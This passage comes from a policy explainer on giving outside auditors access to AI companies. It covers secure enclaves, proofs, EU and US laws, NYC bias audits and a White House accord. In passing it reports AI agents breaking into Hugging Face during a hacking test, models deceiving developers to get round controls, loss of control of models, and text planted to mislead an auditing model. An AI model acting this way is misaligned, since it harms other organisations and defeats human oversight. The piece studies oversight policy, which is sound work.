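The chatbot company could load its log into an enclave, and the auditor could load a secret program for labelling harmful replies. The auditor would receive four counts, and the company wouldn't learn what the program looked for. But because the company couldn't read the program, it couldn't check whether the counts contained hidden information about a particular user. The enclave's public software would have to prevent that, for instance by adding noise to the counts and blocking any other output.

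With a proof, the company would publish a commitment to the log, and the auditor would then choose 100,000 conversations at random from each age group. Suppose a model with 32 billion parameters did the labelling, and each conversation was 4,096 tokens long. At Sable's speed and price, proving all 200,000 labels would cost $12,800 and take 100 GPUs about two days. Private conversations would need a zero-knowledge version of the proof, which might cost more.

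Neither method would stop the company from deleting the worst conversations first. Publishing a commitment at the end of every day would help, because the company couldn't remove old conversations after learning what the auditor wanted to know, though it could still leave some out on the day itself.

### Questions that are hard to write as a program

An auditor may want to know whether the company's staff took complaints about harmful replies seriously. A language model might be able to answer that from a folder of emails, which no simple program can do. *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* proposes putting a trusted model in an enclave in place of a human intermediary. The model would read the emails and give both sides a short answer. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a working version, in which a second model from a different developer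 monitors the first.

This could also make intermediaries easier to find, since an enclave can erase what the model has read, which a person would remember. But the model may misread the emails, as the AI assistants did with the transcripts at OpenAI, and the auditor couldn't read them to check. The company might also plant text in the folder to mislead the model. The model could read only written records, so if an engineer had raised the complaints in a meeting and a manager had dismissed them, the auditor would have to hear about it from the engineer.

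## Who decides how much access an auditor gets?

Unless a law or court order gives outsiders a right of access, the owner decides whether to allow an audit and picks the auditor, the questions and the dates. Enclaves and proofs can protect both sides during an audit, but they can't make an owner take part in one. An auditor who finds the owner's terms too narrow can refuse them, but the owner may then hire someone less demanding. Goyal and colleagues note that even after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, only one external investigation took place, on terms OpenAI had agreed to in advance.

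Some laws limit the owner's say over how much access an auditor gets. Others require the owner to hire an auditor but let the owner and auditor agree on the rest, including access.

| Rule | Who may audit | What they may see | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 | An independent firm that the platform hires | All relevant data and premises | In force |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Researchers whom a regulator approves | The data named in the regulator's request | In force, for non-public data since October 2025 |
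| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The EU's AI Office and experts it appoints | The model, through an API or other means, including source code | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Evaluators whom the developer selects | The model, including versions with few safeguards | Voluntary |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | An independent auditor | Not specified | Enforced since July 2023 |
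| California's SB 53 | No audit required | Not applicable | In force since January 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Auditors whom the developer hires, some of them licensed | Records, staff and systems, as reasonably necessary | Bill in Congress |
| White House accord | An external auditor whom the company hires | Not specified | Voluntary |

### Auditors under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act places its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 37, each must pay for a yearly independent audit of whether it is meeting those duties. The platform has to give the auditor all relevant data, open its premises and answer questions. The auditor must keep what it learns confidential, but the platform can't use confidentiality to obstruct the audit. The platform may cut sensitive material from the published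 report, but regulators receive the full text and the reasons for the cuts.

The platform still chooses the auditor. The Act limits the obvious conflicts of interest. An auditor can't have sold the platform other services on the same matters in the previous 12 months, can't audit it for more than ten years in a row and can't accept a fee that depends on the result. The first reports came out in late 2024, many of them from large accounting and consulting firms such as EY and KPMG. Under the detailed rules, the platform tells its auditor which benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. An auditor who simply adopts those benchmarks checks only whether the platform complied with its own interpretation of the law.

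### Researchers under the Digital Services Act

Article 40 is more unusual because the regulator, not the platform, decides who gets access. A request for non-public data goes through four steps:

1. A researcher applies to a national regulator, which for many of the largest platforms is Ireland's. The researcher must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data safe.
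2. The regulator has 80 working days to decide. If it approves, it sends the platform a request that names the data and the form of access. For sensitive records it can require a secure environment, where the researcher analyses the data without taking it away.
3. The platform has 15 days to object. It may argue that it doesn't have the data, or that access would seriously weaken its security or reveal confidential information such as trade secrets. It must then propose another way to meet the request.
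4. The regulator has 15 days to rule on the objection.

A researcher whose request is disputed can therefore wait almost five months for any data, but the platform can't end the dispute just by calling something a trade secret. The regulator acts as the arbitrator that Brundage and colleagues proposed for such disputes. Platforms must also publish an overview of the data that researchers can request. This helps with the problem Arrow described, because researchers can't ask for a record they don't know exists.

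The best-documented experience so far is with an easier duty in the same article, giving qualified researchers access to public data. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made this access too burdensome and often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. That December, it fined X €120 million, partly because X's terms of service banned eligible researchers from collecting public data themselves. X had been under the duty for more than two years by then, so researchers can evidently have a right of access long before they can rely on it.

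Researchers may also use non-public data only to study systemic risks in the EU, such as harm to children or elections, and what platforms do about them. A journalist or a parents' group without a research organisation behind it can't apply. The Act also doesn't treat every chatbot as a very large platform. In October 2025, OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search function, which is well over the threshold, but a smaller chatbot company would be outside these rules.

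### The AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act gives a public body direct access to models. Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model when the developer's documents aren't enough to determine whether it is complying with the Act. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of scientific experts. It may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and can request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026.

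Article 92 of the EU AI Act could allow white-box access, but it doesn't mention weights or activations, so a developer could argue about what is "appropriate". The officials and experts involved in an evaluation have to protect trade secrets. The article gives outside auditors no right of their own to access, and an evaluation happens only if the AI Office decides to carry one out.

The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, comes closer to routine outside testing. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks. A developer may skip this testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the developer searched early and found no qualified evaluator. The code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most tests, which is also the minimum in the scheme by Charnock and colleagues.

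Signatories also agree that, after a model's release, they will give enough outside evaluators free access to its most capable version, its chains of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. They promise not to train on the evaluators' tests, and not to sue evaluators or suspend their accounts for good-faith work. These terms cover much of what Longpre and colleagues wanted from a safe harbour. But the developer selects the evaluators using criteria it writes and publishes.

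OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta declined in July 2025. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the AI Act, but it can propose other ways of doing so.

### What New York's bias audits found

New York City's Local Law 144 was one of the first laws to require audits of commercial AI systems. An employer that uses certain automated hiring tools must have an independent auditor test them for bias every year, and must publish a summary of the results. The central figure is

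impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The auditor calculates it for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The auditor needs only a table of who applied and who got through, so the owner exposes very little. But the audit doesn't cover age or disability, or check whether the tool picks people who can do the job. The law also sets no passing mark, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool, though doing so might break other laws against discrimination.

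For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices the law requires for job applicants. The other employers may not have broken the law. It covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, has decided its tool is exempt, or is ignoring the law.

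For *Auditing Work* (2024), Lara Groves, Jacob Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked with the law. They concluded that lobbying had narrowed the law's scope until most companies considered their tools exempt, and that auditors had great trouble getting data from employers and from the vendors of the tools. The law required employers to have an audit but gave auditors no right to demand data from vendors.

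Enforcement did little to make up for this. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city agency had received only two complaints in two years. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one breach, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible breaches at the same companies.

### Why California didn't require a report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and describe how they use outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any. They must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days.

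According to Goyal and colleagues, the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 did not trigger mandatory reporting. It happened during a hacking test and hurt nobody, so it fit none of the law's four categories of critical incident. Two of them, tampering with or theft of weights and loss of control of a model, count only if they cause death or bodily injury. The third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that shows a greatly increased catastrophic risk, but it excludes deception in tests designed to elicit it.

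The gap matters for audits because outsiders can't ask to investigate an incident they haven't heard about. In this case the incident became public anyway, and OpenAI chose to give investigators access. A company with a less visible incident could keep it secret without breaking this law.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give auditors of AI companies an explicit nationwide right of access. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It provides for two kinds of audit, both limited to catastrophic risks, which it defines much as California does.

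| | Compliance audit | Independent verification |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Revenue over $50 million and at least $1 billion in spending on AI, over three years | Revenue over $5 billion and at least $10 billion in spending on AI, over three years |
| Question | Does the company follow its own safety framework? | Are the framework and the company's safeguards good enough? |
| Auditor | A competent third party with no financial stake in the company | An organisation licensed by the Commerce Department |
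| Frequency | Every year | Ongoing, with a report at least every six months |
| Security rules the company may impose | Work on its premises, and limits on copying, taking away material or even taking notes | Reasonable rules, narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information |
| Reporting of limits | The auditor describes what information it reviewed | The verifier must describe any material limit on its access |

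In both cases the company must provide the records, staff and systems that the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. It may redact the published reports to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but must describe and justify what it removed. If an official thinks the redactions in a verifier's report go too far, the Commerce Department can read the original and decide. METR had no such way to appeal Anthropic's redactions.

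Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* praises the bill for licensing verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law, where they would soon be out of date. The bill leaves the rules on licences and conflicts of interest to the department, which would have 180 days to write them. One verifier could take "reasonably necessary" access to mean white-box access, while another could take it to mean a folder of test results. Officials may raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it, so a dangerous model below it would escape the audit.

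The proposed FRONTIER Act would close much of California's reporting gap. A developer would have to report a critical incident within 72 hours, and loss of control of a model would count as one even if nobody was hurt. The Commerce Department could then order a new assessment of the largest companies. But the bill does not define loss of control. After the attack on Hugging Face, one of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

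Passing the bill could also have a downside for auditors. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the bill would stop states from imposing their own new duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, incident reporting and outside audits. The summary names laws in California, New York and Illinois as the target. The Illinois measure, SB 315, requires independent audits, as IAPP's *A view from DC* notes. The bill would leave state laws that protect children in place.

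OpenAI supports the bill, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The article describes the bill as requiring companies to embed outside evaluators, but the bill's text provides for ongoing assessment and access to staff, which is less than embedding evaluators. Six members of Congress from both parties introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Congress was moving slowly on AI in general. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

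### The White House commitments

While the bill was pending, the White House got promises directly from the companies. On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and NVIDIA and the president of OpenAI signed a two-page accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that each company should have internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work, and a board committee that receives the reports. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

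The accord had no dates until 3 December. The six companies then agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to the Reuters report *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* in The Jerusalem Post. Each auditor may therefore start work a month before there is a standard to audit against. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

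None of these reports gives the terms of access. The public doesn't know whether the auditors will see weights, logs or internal test results, how independent of the company they must be, or whether anyone outside the company will read the findings. A company could presumably name an evaluator it already works with, under their existing terms. The administration has also been private about its own reviews. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked it to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models so that Congress could use it in writing legislation.

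The accord may still be useful because it commits all six companies at once, which reduces the worry that a company will expose more than its rivals do. But it is closer to Local Law 144 than to Article 40, because it requires companies to hire an auditor without stating that the auditor has a right to see anything. Unlike Local Law 144, it also sets no fine for companies that ignore it.

### Do legal duties work better than bargains?

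A legal duty can change an owner's decision even if its view of the risks stays the same. In the earlier example with invented figures, a company refused tests on its weights because it expected to end up $200,000 worse off. A fine would make the company agree if

chance of paying the fine × size of the fine > $200,000

The FRONTIER Act allows fines of up to $1 million per violation for each day the violation continues. A refusal that lasted 30 days could cost $30 million, so even a 0.7% chance of paying the full fine would be enough to deter it. But if the weights were worth $50 billion, a 0.1% chance of losing them would be an expected loss of $50 million, and the company might rather pay the fine. For such a company, the clause that lets the Attorney General ask a court to order compliance matters more.

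The company's other mistake in that example was to hand over a full user log because users would bear most of the loss. A duty to give auditors more access would make this worse. The company needs a rule that limits what it may share, such as Article 40's test that access be necessary and proportionate, with a secure environment for sensitive data.

Companies can fairly object that mandatory audits would expose their secrets to more people. Under the FRONTIER Act, an annual auditor, a licensed verifier with its subcontractors and a government office would all receive sensitive material. The Commerce Department could end up with full reports on the weaknesses of every leading developer, which would make it an attractive target for spies. The bill exempts the verifiers' reports from freedom of information requests, but this wouldn't protect them from theft.

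Laws can reduce the danger by requiring auditors to work on the owner's premises or in a secure environment, as several of these do. But such limits can be too strict. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, a compliance auditor might have to read thousands of pages without taking notes and then write a report from memory. Another auditor would have trouble checking that report, and the company could easily dispute it.

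A bad law is more likely to lead to superficial audits than to stolen weights. If the law requires only a certificate and the owner chooses who issues it, auditors may compete to be quick, cheap and undemanding. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that without standards, clear responsibilities and a duty to fix faults, outside evaluations could become "a checkbox exercise". New York's experience supports her warning. The FRONTIER Act would give verifiers a reason to be thorough by letting the government withdraw a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to be unsafe. But the bill would weaken that incentive by protecting verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe.

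Negotiated access does have advantages. It can begin within hours, as it did at OpenAI, while a disputed request under Article 40 could take months. It can also cover questions that legislators did not anticipate, such as METR's at Anthropic. A legal minimum might make companies less willing to offer anything beyond it.

These are good reasons to let companies offer more access than the law requires, but they do little to justify having no legal minimum. Auditors with a legal right to return don't have to worry about whether the company will invite them back. Local Law 144 is evidence against requiring an audit without also deciding what the auditor may see, who settles disputes over secrecy and what happens after a bad result. It is weaker evidence against mandatory audits in general, although some people treat it that way.

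### The chatbot company's legal duties

None of these rules would help the auditor who wants to know whether the invented chatbot gives teenagers more harmful replies. The company has 5 million users, far below the 45 million at which the Digital Services Act would let a vetted researcher request its logs. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office could choose to examine the underlying model, but this auditor needs the logs. Local Law 144 covers hiring. The FRONTIER Act covers catastrophes, and 2,000 harmful conversations with children would probably not count as one. The auditor would have to ask the company for permission.
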